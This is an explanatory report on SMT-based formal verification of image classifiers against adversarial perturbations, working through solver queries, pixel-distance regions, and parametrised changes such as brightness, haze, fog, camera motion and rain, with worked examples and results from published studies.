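# Finding adversarial perturbations in image classifiers with SMT solvers, and why the cost grows exponentially with the number of features

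## What an SMT solver is asked about an image classifier

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true, where the formula may contain statements about numbers, such as linear inequalities, as well as "and", "or" and "not". Programs that solve this problem are called SMT solvers. Researchers have used them since at least 2010 to check neural networks, including image classifiers. For an image classifier, the solver usually checks whether a defined set of slightly altered versions of one photograph contains a version that a person would label as before but the network labels differently. If the solver finishes its search, it either produces such an image or proves that the set contains none.

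The method is attractive because it provides a proof, but the amount of computation it needs limits its use. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) applied an SMT solver to several well-known image networks and concluded that verification is "exponential in the number of features and has prohibitive complexity for larger images". They also expected parallel computing to improve its performance significantly. Both statements need some definitions before anyone can test them.

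### Pixels, scores and adversarial perturbations

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and therefore 784 numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs often rescale it to between 0 and 1.

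The list then passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum z. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which don't change afterwards. The last layer outputs one score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

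A deliberately tiny classifier shows the arithmetic. Its images have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and it has two ReLUs:

    h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
    h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Let h₁ be the score of class A and h₂ the score of class B. The image (0.8, 0.3) gives h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.1, so the predicted class is A.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that alters the class a network assigns but not the class a person would assign. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to find such changes for deep image networks. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that makes the network assign that label while every pixel stays within its permitted range. They could only approximate the smallest change, but in every network they studied, they found a barely visible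 one for every image they tried. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much faster way to produce them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the phenomenon back before deep learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

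### The formula and its answers

Three lines are enough to show what an SMT solver works on:

    0 ≤ x ≤ 1
    y = 2x − 1
    y ≥ 0.5  or  y ≤ −2

The solver looks for real numbers x and y that make all three lines true at once. The values x = 0.8 and y = 0.6 do, so the formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns SAT with those values. If the first line were 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.7 instead, y would have to lie between −1 and 0.4, neither half of the last line could hold, and the solver would return UNSAT. The "theory" in the name is the branch of mathematics that gives the symbols their meaning, here linear arithmetic over the real numbers. In the standard architecture, described in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), one component chooses which side of each "or" to try, and another checks whether the resulting inequalities are compatible.

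A query about a classifier has the same form but is much longer. Some lines restrict the pixel values to the perturbation region, the set of altered images around one original on which the class must stay the same. Others relate each neuron's value to the values in the previous layer. The rest give the condition for failure, which is that another class scores higher than the original one. For a classifier of ten digits, this condition consists of nine inequalities joined by "or".

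The formula describes a counterexample, an image in the region that the network classifies differently from the original, so UNSAT means that no such image exists. Newcomers tend to expect the reverse, that SAT means the network has passed. Every specification in the annual competition for neural network verifiers still defines a counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The first version of the competition's specification language was a subset of SMT-LIB, a language that SMT solvers widely use.

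Both definite answers, SAT and UNSAT, can be worked out by hand for the two-pixel classifier. If each pixel can move by at most 0.1 from (0.8, 0.3), then x₁ is at least 0.7 and x₂ is at most 0.4, so h₁ is at least 0.3. If h₂ is zero, class B loses. If h₂ is positive, h₂ − h₁ equals 2x₂ − 1, which is at most −0.2, so class B loses again. No counterexample exists, so the answer is UNSAT. One ReLU splits this argument into two cases, and a real network has thousands of ReLUs. If each pixel can instead move by up to 0.25, the image (0.8, 0.55) is allowed and scores 0.25 for A and 0.35 for B. The answer is then SAT, with that image as the counterexample.

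Often the solver runs out of time before it reaches either answer. A timeout does not show whether the region is safe or contains a counterexample that the search had not yet reached. The competition therefore gives no points for a timeout or an "unknown". It gives 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer.

### What an UNSAT answer covers

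An UNSAT answer establishes local robustness, meaning that the classifier assigns the same class to every image in the perturbation region around a given image. This definition is easy to write incorrectly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula that requires only that each image in the region have some highest-scoring class, which is true of any network. The text below the formula correctly explains that the same class must score highest throughout the region.

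A local robustness proof covers only one photograph and its altered versions, so each new photograph needs its own proof. A benchmark in the competition might therefore pair one MNIST classifier with 100 input images, each a separate query. *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, a blog post on the 2016 paper, counts this as a serious limitation, since a user would like to know whether the classifier withstands every perturbation below a certain size, on any image. The post also questions the assumption that a person would give every image in the region the same label. The solver cannot check that assumption, so whoever defines the region has to justify it.

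### Searches that find nothing

A single misclassified image in the region proves that the classifier is not robust there, whichever method finds it. The methods differ in what we can conclude when they find none.

Testing runs the network on a selection of images. Even if all of them pass, the tester can only extrapolate to other images. The Huang and Kroening survey covers coverage measures, which are meant to show how much of a network's behaviour a set of tests has exercised. High coverage suggests a lower chance of undetected errors but doesn't rule them out. Random sampling is a particularly weak guide. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial images as lying in "pockets" that random samples around an image rarely hit. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The results were hardly readable, yet the network still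 classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

A gradient-based attack is a better-informed search. It computes the gradient, which records how fast the network's error grows as each pixel changes, and moves the image in a direction that makes the error larger. In the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues the altered image is

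    x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the error function used in training and ε is the size of the step. Every pixel goes up or down by ε, whichever is worse for the network. This takes very little time and often succeeds. When it fails, however, the attacker has learned that one route through the region led nowhere, and the region contains a vast number of others.

An attack that fails to find a misclassified image does not prove that none exists, as an experiment by Huang and colleagues on a single handwritten 7 shows. The JSMA attack, which uses derivatives of the network's outputs to choose which pixels to change, found a misclassified image at a Euclidean distance of 0.17 from the original. A search along many paths, with the same change allowed to each pixel, found one at 0.14. Someone who had run only the attack, with a limit of 0.15, would have found nothing and would have been wrong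 to call the region safe. One image proves little about how often this happens.

Verification covers the whole region, so if a trustworthy verifier reports that there is no adversarial perturbation, none exists there. A sound verifier never reports an unsafe region as safe, and a complete one always reaches a definite answer if given enough time. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but useless, and a complete verifier may still time out on every query in practice. Usage varies slightly between papers. Katz and colleagues call a procedure sound only if both its SAT and UNSAT answers are correct.

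### From a robot arm to image networks

Early work in the field shows why a verifier might be sound without being complete. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published a method for proving that a network's output always stays within given bounds. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) examines their case study in detail. It was a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its six joints. The network had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples.

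The network's neurons applied a sigmoid, a smooth curve that linear arithmetic cannot express. Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced the network with a coarser, abstract version that a solver called HySAT could handle. They built the abstraction so that if the abstract network is safe, the real one is too. But the abstract network may produce an unsafe output for an input that the real network handles safely. They called such an input a spurious counterexample. When one appeared, the procedure made the abstraction slightly closer to the real network and tried again. It stopped once it had either a proof of safety or an input that was unsafe for both networks. Retraining the real network with spurious counterexamples as extra data also brought its outputs closer to the safe range.

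Huang and colleagues put the largest network the 2010 method could handle at six neurons, three of them hidden. Katz and colleagues put the limit of the dedicated tools that preceded theirs at a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Both limits are far too small for images, since even a small digit classifier can have 21,632 neurons in its first layer. Another problem was that the 2010 method checked whether outputs stay within a range, which is a poor fit for image classifiers. As the blog post on the 2010 paper points out, clipping an output is enough to keep it within bounds, and it is unclear what an output range would mean for a network that chooses between "pizza" and "not pizza".

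Two papers at the 2017 Computer Aided Verification conference extended SMT solving to larger networks. Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that handles ReLUs directly, and used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs. Huang and colleagues presented DLV, which searches a finite grid of changes layer by layer, and ran it on selected dimensions of an image network with 138 million parameters.

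### Three meanings of "feature"

The remark that computation grows exponentially with the number of features comes from the DLV paper, and its meaning depends on what counts as a feature. In most machine-learning papers, "features" would mean input features, the individual numbers fed to the network. An MNIST digit has 784 of them. Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks with provable guarantees*, gives the example of a 4,000 × 2,000-pixel, three-colour photograph of a tree, which has 24 million.

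In the DLV paper, a feature is a set of dimensions that the search changes together, which this report calls a feature group. The dimensions can be neuron values instead of pixels. The MNIST experiments use the values of at most 150 neurons in the first hidden layer, and the published settings put five in each group, giving at most 30 feature groups for an image with 784 input features.

Changes in weather or lighting are described by perturbation parameters, which are counted separately from input features. If the whole picture grows brighter by an amount b, every pixel value xᵢ becomes xᵢ + b. All 784 input features change, but a single perturbation parameter, b, controls them. The density of fog is another such parameter.

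The number of combinations to search depends heavily on which features may change. Suppose each feature can only be changed or left alone. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit then give 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10²³⁶. Thirty feature groups give 2³⁰, about a billion, which a computer can enumerate, and a single brightness setting gives two. Real searches are more complicated, because a pixel or a brightness level can take many values and a solver can rule out many combinations at once. The exponent can also be the number of ReLUs rather than the number of features, as in the worst case of 2ⁿ subproblems that Katz and colleagues give for a plain encoding of a network with n ReLUs.

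## Choosing image changes that leave the human label alone: pixel noise, lighting, fog and rain

An SMT solver can only search a set of images that someone has described exactly, and no formula defines "looks the same to a person". People train neural networks to classify images because nobody can write down the function from images to human labels. The user therefore has to supply the perturbation region, and Huang and colleagues leave the choice of permitted changes to the person who knows the application.

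The DLV paper gives scratches, camera angle, lighting and weather as examples of such changes, but its experiments model none of them. DLV raises or lowers selected values, usually those of hidden neurons, by a fixed amount (1 in the MNIST runs) and then looks for an input image that would produce the shifted values. It has no setting for how dense fog is or how dark a street is. Working in hidden layers also makes it harder to defend the claim that the human label stays the same. The paper formally assumes that a human observer would consider the shifted neuron values close enough to deserve the same class, but people judge images and have no basis for judging neuron values.

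Later studies have defined regions of allowed changes in lighting, haze and camera movement, but most verification work still starts from a simpler limit on how much pixel values may change.

### Four measures of a pixel change

The usual region contains all images within a fixed distance of the original. If dᵢ is the change to input feature i, four distances are common:

    L∞: the largest |dᵢ|
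    L1: the sum of all |dᵢ|
    L2: the square root of the sum of all dᵢ²
    L0: the number of values with dᵢ ≠ 0

Suppose a change adds 0.3 to one pixel of a greyscale image, subtracts 0.4 from another and leaves the rest unchanged. Its distance from the original is 0.4 in L∞, 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 2 in L0.

An L∞ region with radius 0.1 lets every pixel change independently by up to 0.1, which is what verification papers usually mean by noise. An L1 region limits the sum of the changes, which can be concentrated in one conspicuous pixel or spread faintly across the whole image. L2 is Euclidean distance, so a large change to one pixel counts for more than smaller changes with the same total spread over many pixels. An L0 region with radius 25 lets any 25 pixels take any permitted value, which could represent a scratch or a speck of dirt.

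The choice of distance also affects the constraints given to the solver. An L∞ region needs two linear inequalities per pixel. An L1 region needs an extra variable tᵢ for each pixel's change dᵢ, with tᵢ ≥ dᵢ and tᵢ ≥ −dᵢ, and one inequality that limits the sum of the tᵢ. The L2 distance contains squares, so a solver for linear arithmetic has to replace the round region with a flat-sided shape that encloses it. An L0 region limits how many pixels can change, so the solver has to choose which ones. Even with a limit of two, an MNIST digit has 306,936 possible pairs.

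Published distances are not always comparable. Huang and colleagues give an L2 distance of 0.14 and an L1 distance of 0.02 for the altered 7 that DLV found, but under the definitions above, the L1 distance can never be smaller than the L2 distance. The figures fit if both are averages over the 784 pixels. Sixteen pixels that flip between black and white give a mean change of 16/784, or 0.02, and a root mean square change of 0.14. On that reading, the plain L2 distance is 4, and anyone who compared the two images would see the difference.

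### Regions in which the human label changes

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the reverse of an adversarial perturbation, in which a small change to an image alters the human label but not the network's output. They call the changed image an invariance adversarial example. If it lies inside the perturbation region, a locally robust network must misclassify it.

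To make these images from MNIST digits, they took training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, picked the one closest to the original, and altered the original to resemble it more, within the permitted distance. They did this for 100 test digits under each distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original one.

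| Region | Success rate, automatic changes | Success rate, changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | – |
| L∞, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The successful L0 changes touched about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Careless labelling can't explain these rates, since all the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 untouched digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, its answer is correct and stays the same throughout the L∞ region of radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the certificate, but it agreed with the new human labels on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about as good as guessing.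 The certificate was mathematically correct, but the region it covered was large enough to include images that people labeled differently.

Networks that resisted larger changes did worse on this test. On the successful L0 examples, an undefended network matched the human label 80% of the time, while one designed to withstand L0 changes matched it 38% of the time. Training for robustness over too large a region therefore does some harm, because the network learns to ignore strokes that people use to tell digits apart.

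Both SAT and UNSAT answers become unreliable when the region of allowed changes is too large. UNSAT may then prove that the network keeps the same label even when the correct label has changed. SAT may return an image of a 3 that has been changed into a 5. The network correctly labels it 5, but the query counts this as a failure.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no network can be robust on both a 3 and a 5 at an L∞ radius of 0.5. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within that distance of every image, so the regions around the 3 and the 5 both contain it. A radius of 0.4 is close to this limit, since it lets a white stroke fade to 0.6 while a new one appears at 0.4 on the black background.

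For photographs, the evidence is a set of examples, with no comparable success rates. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain. Both are valid labels in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Random noise of the same size looks meaningless to a viewer, so an engineer who checks a region by looking at a few noisy samples will tend to approve a radius that is too large. The difference between 37% and 88% in the table suggests a stricter check, in which people edit the image by hand within the limit to try to change its label.

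A better distance formula would not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification task itself, because such a distance would let you label any image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Brightness and contrast

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, used one perturbation parameter each for brightness and contrast:

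    brightness:  x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b,            −β ≤ b ≤ β
    contrast:    x′ᵢ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ),     1 − γ ≤ c ≤ 1 + γ

Here xᵢ is the original pixel value, x′ᵢ the altered one and μ a fixed reference grey. Values of c above 1 move pixels away from μ, and values below 1 move them towards μ. An extra layer in front of the network did this arithmetic, so an ordinary verifier could treat b or c as an input. Brightness combines easily with noise, because b is added to pixels that may themselves vary. Contrast multiplies the pixel value by c. If both could vary, the formula would contain a product of two unknowns, which linear arithmetic excludes. The photograph therefore has to stay fixed when c varies.

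The network was an Airbus prototype for recognising objects during taxiing, and the company doesn't intend to use this version in a product. It sorts greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object, and has about 8,000 ReLUs. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. For these images, Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier that builds on Reluplex, to test noise limits up to 0.2 combined with brightness limits up to 0.5, and separately contrast limits γ from 0.1 to 0.9.

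They avoided many of these queries by using the order of the limits. Their algorithm starts with the smallest brightness limit and the largest noise limit. If Marabou finds a counterexample, it is also a counterexample for every larger brightness limit at that noise limit, so the algorithm lowers the noise limit. If Marabou proves that none exists, the proof also covers every smaller noise limit at that brightness limit, so the algorithm raises the brightness limit. Each answer settles the rest of a row or column of the grid, so the number of calls to Marabou grows with the grid's side length instead of its area.

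The number of queries fell by 59% for noise and brightness, to 13,231. For contrast, where a binary search does the same job on a single parameter, it fell by 62%, to 3,915. Even with limits of 22,500 seconds per query and 80 hours per image, 48 of the 1,145 images hit a timeout in the noise and brightness runs. No contrast query timed out, which fits the expectation that one free number is easier to search than a thousand.

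Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. When the limits are equal, that ordering follows from the definitions. A brightness change of at most 0.1 is also an L∞ change of at most 0.1, so any network robust to noise within that limit is also robust to brightness changes within it. With their μ of 0.2585, a contrast change of γ moves a pixel by at most about 0.74γ, so similar reasoning applies to contrast. The experiments show how large the difference is for this network.

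The brightness formula also ignores sensor saturation. When b is 0.5, the formula turns a pixel at 0.9 into 1.4, whereas a real sensor would record 1. The overexposed photograph is therefore not on the straight line of images that the formula describes, and a proof about that line doesn't cover it. This hardly matters for small shifts and mid-grey scenes, but a shift of 0.5 is half the range and pushes every pixel above 0.5 past the sensor's limit.

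Saturation is easy to add. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, included it in their own formula for contrast, where e runs from 0 towards 1:

    x′ᵢ = max(0, min(1, (xᵢ − 0.5e) / (1 − e)))

They tested networks against this change but did not submit it to a solver. The formula as written doesn't suit a solver because the unknown e appears in the denominator. Substituting c = 1/(1 − e) turns the fraction into 0.5 + c(xᵢ − 0.5), which is the runway formula with μ = 0.5. The max and the min add flat pieces, which a solver that can handle ReLUs can also handle.

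The two studies therefore mean different changes by "contrast". One allows increases and decreases around a dark grey without saturation, while the other allows only increases around a middle grey with saturation. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) documents the same problem in two widely used testing tools, which both offer "Gaussian Blur" in five levels of severity, but with levels that don't match. A claim that a network withstands blur at level 3, or contrast up to 0.4, is hard to interpret without the formula used to change the image.

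### Haze

Haze scatters light, washes out colours and lays a veil over the picture. Paterson and colleagues assume that the veil is equally thick everywhere and mix each pixel with a fixed haze colour C:

    x′ᵢ = (1 − e)xᵢ + eC

At e = 0 the photograph is unchanged, and at e = 1 only the haze colour is left.

For example, a red pixel on a traffic sign might have the values 0.8 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.1 for blue, and a light grey haze might have 0.9 in all three channels. If the haze has weight e = 0.25, red becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.825. The same formula gives 0.375 for green and 0.3 for blue. At e = 0.5, the pixel is (0.85, 0.55, 0.5), a greyish pink, and the difference between red and blue has halved from 0.7 to 0.35.

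For one given photograph, the original values and the haze colour are constants. If e may go up to 0.5, the solver receives these lines for the pixel:

    0 ≤ e ≤ 0.5
    red   = 0.8 + 0.1e
    green = 0.2 + 0.7e
    blue  = 0.1 + 0.8e

Every other pixel gets three equations of the same kind with the same e. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input features, and one perturbation parameter controls them all. If the haze brightness C is also uncertain, say between 0.7 and 0.9, then eC multiplies two unknowns. Replacing eC with a new variable u and requiring 0.7e ≤ u ≤ 0.9e makes the constraints linear again but adds a second parameter.

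Widening an L∞ noise region until it contains the hazy images would be a poor substitute, because those images form a single line and the region would include many others. The blue value above changes by 0.4, so the region would need a radius of at least 0.4, the size at which people relabelled 88% of the hand-altered digits.

Paterson and colleagues used Marabou to find the smallest e at which a network fails. Their first case was classifying speed-limit signs into seven classes. They ran the solver on 30 images with each of two small ReLU networks, which were 81.6% and 84.7% accurate. Robustness to noise was a poor predictor of robustness to haze. On one sign, the second network appeared more robust to noise, failing at an L∞ distance of 0.006 compared with 0.002 for the first, but it withstood haze only up to 0.525, compared with 0.623 for the first. The noise figures are coarse because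 the search stopped once it had narrowed the threshold to about 0.002, but the haze figures differ by about fifty times that amount.

Some of these thresholds are so high that the human label is in doubt. At e = 0.83, where one network first failed on one sign, only 17% of the original contrast is left. Paterson and colleagues leave the judgement to engineers, who can look at the hazy images at which a network fails. They also noticed that their two most accurate networks hardly ever failed on one class of sign, whatever the haze. Both networks assign that class to a plain rectangle in the haze colour, so they would still output that speed limit when no sign was visible, which is the kind of excessive stability that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

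The solver and ordinary testing gave the same haze thresholds for all 30 signs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they differed for one image out of 30, a picture of a truck. Testing first found a failure at e = 0.365, but Marabou found that the network already classified the truck as an automobile at 0.0723. The network was still wrong at 0.15, right at 0.18 and 0.2, and wrong again at 0.365, where it classified the truck as a bird.

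The test missed the failure at 0.1 because it used binary search, which assumes that a network that fails at one haze level fails at all higher ones. To end near 0.365, the search must have found a failure at 0.5, a correct answer at 0.25, a failure at 0.375 and a correct answer at 0.3125. It never tested a level between 0 and 0.25. The example is good evidence against binary search but weaker evidence for the solver, because running the network at e = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on takes 100 quick evaluations and would also have caught the failure.

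With one parameter and ordinary image files, it is possible to test every version of a photograph. As white haze thickens, a pixel that starts at v on the file's whole-number scale from 0 to 255 can change at most 255 − v times before it reaches white, and all pixels with the same starting value change together. Summed over the 256 possible starting values, this gives 32,640 changes, so a photograph of any size has at most 32,641 different hazy versions. A computer can run a small network on all of them, and if none fails, this proves that the network withstands the haze on that photograph when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. VeriVis, a tool from 2017, also enumerated the settings of image transformations. Enumeration becomes less practical when several parameters vary together or noise is added. A solver also covers the unrounded images in between, which matters if the haze occurs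 before the camera software resizes or rescales the picture.

*DeepCert* examined blur as its third image change, again only with tests. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights follow a bell curve whose width is the parameter. For a fixed photograph, the new pixel is linear in the weights, but the weights are not linear in the width. A simple workaround is to blur the photograph once, by the largest permitted amount, and mix the sharp and blurred versions as in the haze formula. This gives the solver one linear parameter, though an equal mix of the two versions is not quite the same as a slightly blurred photograph.

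### Fog that thickens with distance

Real fog hides a distant building before it hides a nearby sign. The standard description is Koschmieder's law, which gives every pixel its own mixture according to the distance Dᵢ of the object it shows:

    x′ᵢ = tᵢxᵢ + (1 − tᵢ)A,     tᵢ = exp(−kDᵢ)

A is the colour of the fog, k is its density, and tᵢ is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. With k = 0.02 per metre, 67% of the light from a sign 20 metres away reaches the camera, but less than 2% of the light from a building 200 metres away does. No single value of e in the haze formula can produce both percentages.

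If a picture shows only the sign, all its pixels have practically the same distance and therefore the same t. The law then reduces to the haze formula with e = 1 − t, so the uniform haze in *DeepCert* is reasonable for cropped traffic signs. In a whole road scene, t varies from pixel to pixel, so uniform haze is unsuitable. Computing t then requires the distance of every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record, and any uncertainty about the distances adds parameters.

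If the distances and the fog colour are known, the density k is the only parameter. Linear arithmetic can't express the exponential, but straight lines can enclose it over a short range of k. For the sign at 20 metres, as k goes from 0.02 to 0.03, t falls from 0.670 to 0.549 along a slightly convex curve. The straight line between the end points lies above the curve by at most about 0.003, and a tangent bounds it from below. The solver then works with a narrow band of values for each pixel. Because these bands contain every foggy image in the range, an UNSAT result also holds for the exact fog formula. A SAT result has to be checked, since the solver may have combined pixel values that no single density produces.

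### A moving camera

Durand, Gariel and colleagues used bands of this kind for changes in camera position and angle in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which covers flat scenes such as traffic signs, road markings and runways. A homography relates two photographs of a flat surface taken from different viewpoints. This mapping keeps straight lines straight but allows perspective. Six perturbation parameters describe the camera's movement, three for rotation and three for displacement.

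Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. The pixel at horizontal position u in the new picture then shows what was at position u₀ in the old one:

    u₀ = m + f · (f sin ψ + (u − m) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − m) sin ψ)

Here m is the middle of the picture and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100 and a turn of 5 degrees, the middle pixel takes its value from 8.7 pixels away, and a pixel 40 places to its right takes its value from 10.5 pixels away. A pixel's value can change abruptly during the turn. In one of their examples, a turn of up to 10 degrees changes a single pixel from black to white and then to grey as the edge of a sign passes over it.

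Durand and colleagues divide the range of angles into pieces, compute the pixel's value at sample angles in each piece, and fit one straight line below the samples and another above. The true value might still cross a line between two samples, so they calculate how fast the value can change with the angle (its Lipschitz constant), use this to find the furthest it could cross, and shift the line by that amount. The shifted lines enclose the pixel's value at every angle in the range. Because the lines depend on the angle, the verifier also keeps some of the relationship between pixels that move together, which a separate interval for each pixel would lose.

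One paper on verifying classifiers against camera motion reports computation up to 89% faster and bounds 7% tighter than an earlier method of the same type. It also reports weaknesses to camera motion in networks from the annual verification competition and in a classifier for runway visibility. The paper describes this as the first formal verification of projective transformations. Unless the camera only rotates in place, the guarantee requires a flat scene in which no object moves in front of another as the viewpoint shifts. In the paper's illustration of the space of image changes, snow and lens flare lie further out than camera motion.

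### Rain

Haze and camera motion change a picture smoothly and can be described with a few parameters. Each rain streak has two position coordinates, a length and an angle, so 100 streaks need 400 numbers, not counting width or brightness. Rain also changes pixels abruptly, because a streak either covers a pixel or doesn't. For a 32 × 32 pixel image with 100 movable streaks, the solver would have to handle 102,400 yes-or-no conditions on top of the network's own case splits.

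The simplest way to reduce this is to fix the rain. One draws a pattern of streaks, with a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and lets only its strength s vary:

    x′ᵢ = xᵢ + s·mᵢ(C − xᵢ)

C is the colour of the streaks. For a given photograph and pattern, the formula is linear in its only parameter, s, as with haze. A proof then covers only this pattern, at every permitted strength. Blending several patterns doesn't produce the patterns between them, because two faint streaks side by side are not the same as one clear streak halfway between.

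Testing avoids these restrictions but provides no proof. *DeepTest* (2017), by Tian, Pei and colleagues, tests networks that drive cars. It alters road photographs, choosing changes that activate as many neurons as possible, and checks whether the network still behaves consistently. According to the survey *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), the alterations include changes in brightness and contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. The rain consisted of lines drawn over the photograph.

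Zhang and colleagues argued in *DeepRoad* (2018) that drawing rain as a group of lines doesn't reproduce the look of a wet road, and that the fog looked unrealistic too. They trained a generative network to turn ordinary road scenes into scenes with heavy snow or hard rain. Their objection is stronger for verification than for testing, because a proof about crude rain covers only pictures that no camera will take, while a test with crude rain may still find a real weakness.

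A generative model can also become part of the solver's query. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, start with a network G that has learned a type of change from examples. It takes the original photograph x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered photograph. The perturbation region consists of everything G can produce while z stays within a limit δ:

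    { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Two other networks, μ and σ, give a typical setting for the photograph x and the usual spread around it. Wu and colleagues connect the output of G to the input of the classifier and verify the two as one network. The perturbation parameters are the numbers in z, so the search again has few free inputs, but the solver must also handle all the neurons of G.

Wu and colleagues trained generators to produce changes in scale, brightness, contrast and blur for MNIST, and in brightness and fog for CIFAR-10. The final layer of such generators usually applies a sigmoid or similar S-shaped curve, which most verifiers handle poorly. Wu and colleagues enclose the curve between straight lines and look for a counterexample. If it is spurious, they tighten the enclosure around that point and try again, much as Pulina and Tacchella did in 2010. On sigmoid networks, this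 method outperformed the verifiers they compared it with. They also obtained substantially stronger certificates against a particular change for classifiers trained to withstand it. The Marabou team later submitted a problem of this kind to the annual verification competition. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), it joins a generator to an MNIST classifier, and the learned change is a shear, which slants the digit.

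Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. A person can inspect a counterexample and decide whether the classifier failed or G produced an implausible picture. An UNSAT result provides no image to inspect, so it doesn't reveal which realistic images G fails to produce. The theory behind their region shows that, under favourable training conditions and with high probability, G can come within a small distance of a real altered photograph, but not that it can reproduce the photograph exactly. A classifier could therefore be right on every generated image and still misclassify a real one nearby. Adding a noise region of that small radius around each generated image would cover the real photograph, but it would also let every pixel vary again.

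## Encoding the network and letting the solver search

The perturbation region supplies only the first lines of an SMT query. The remaining lines describe the network and the failure that the solver should look for. A classifier with two pixels and two ReLUs is small enough to translate completely and solve by hand:

    h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
    h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.2)
    m  = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂

Here m is the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the other class. For the original image, (0.5, 0.5), both ReLUs output zero, so the margin is 0.3. The class changes when the margin is 0 or less. Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.2.

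### From network to formula

The complete query has eight lines:

    0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.7
    0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.7
    z₁ = x₁ − x₂
    z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.2
    (z₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁)  or  (z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0)
    (z₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ = z₂)  or  (z₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0)
    m = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂
    m ≤ 0

The first two lines bound the inputs. Each neuron then gets two variables, z for the weighted sum it receives and h for its output. The equation that defines z is linear however large the network is, because the weights are fixed.

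The "or" lines encode the ReLUs. The left half describes the active phase, in which the neuron passes its sum on, and the right half the inactive phase, in which it outputs zero. At z = 0 both halves hold and give the same output, so the overlap does no harm. In SMT-LIB, a ReLU takes a single line, where "ite" means "if, then, else":

    (assert (= h (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))

The last line negates the property to prove. The user wants to show that m > 0 for every image in the region, so the solver searches for an image with m ≤ 0. This counts a tie between the two classes as a failure, which is slightly stricter than counting only a higher score for the other class. It is also convenient because the basic linear method handles ≤ directly but needs an extension for strict inequalities.

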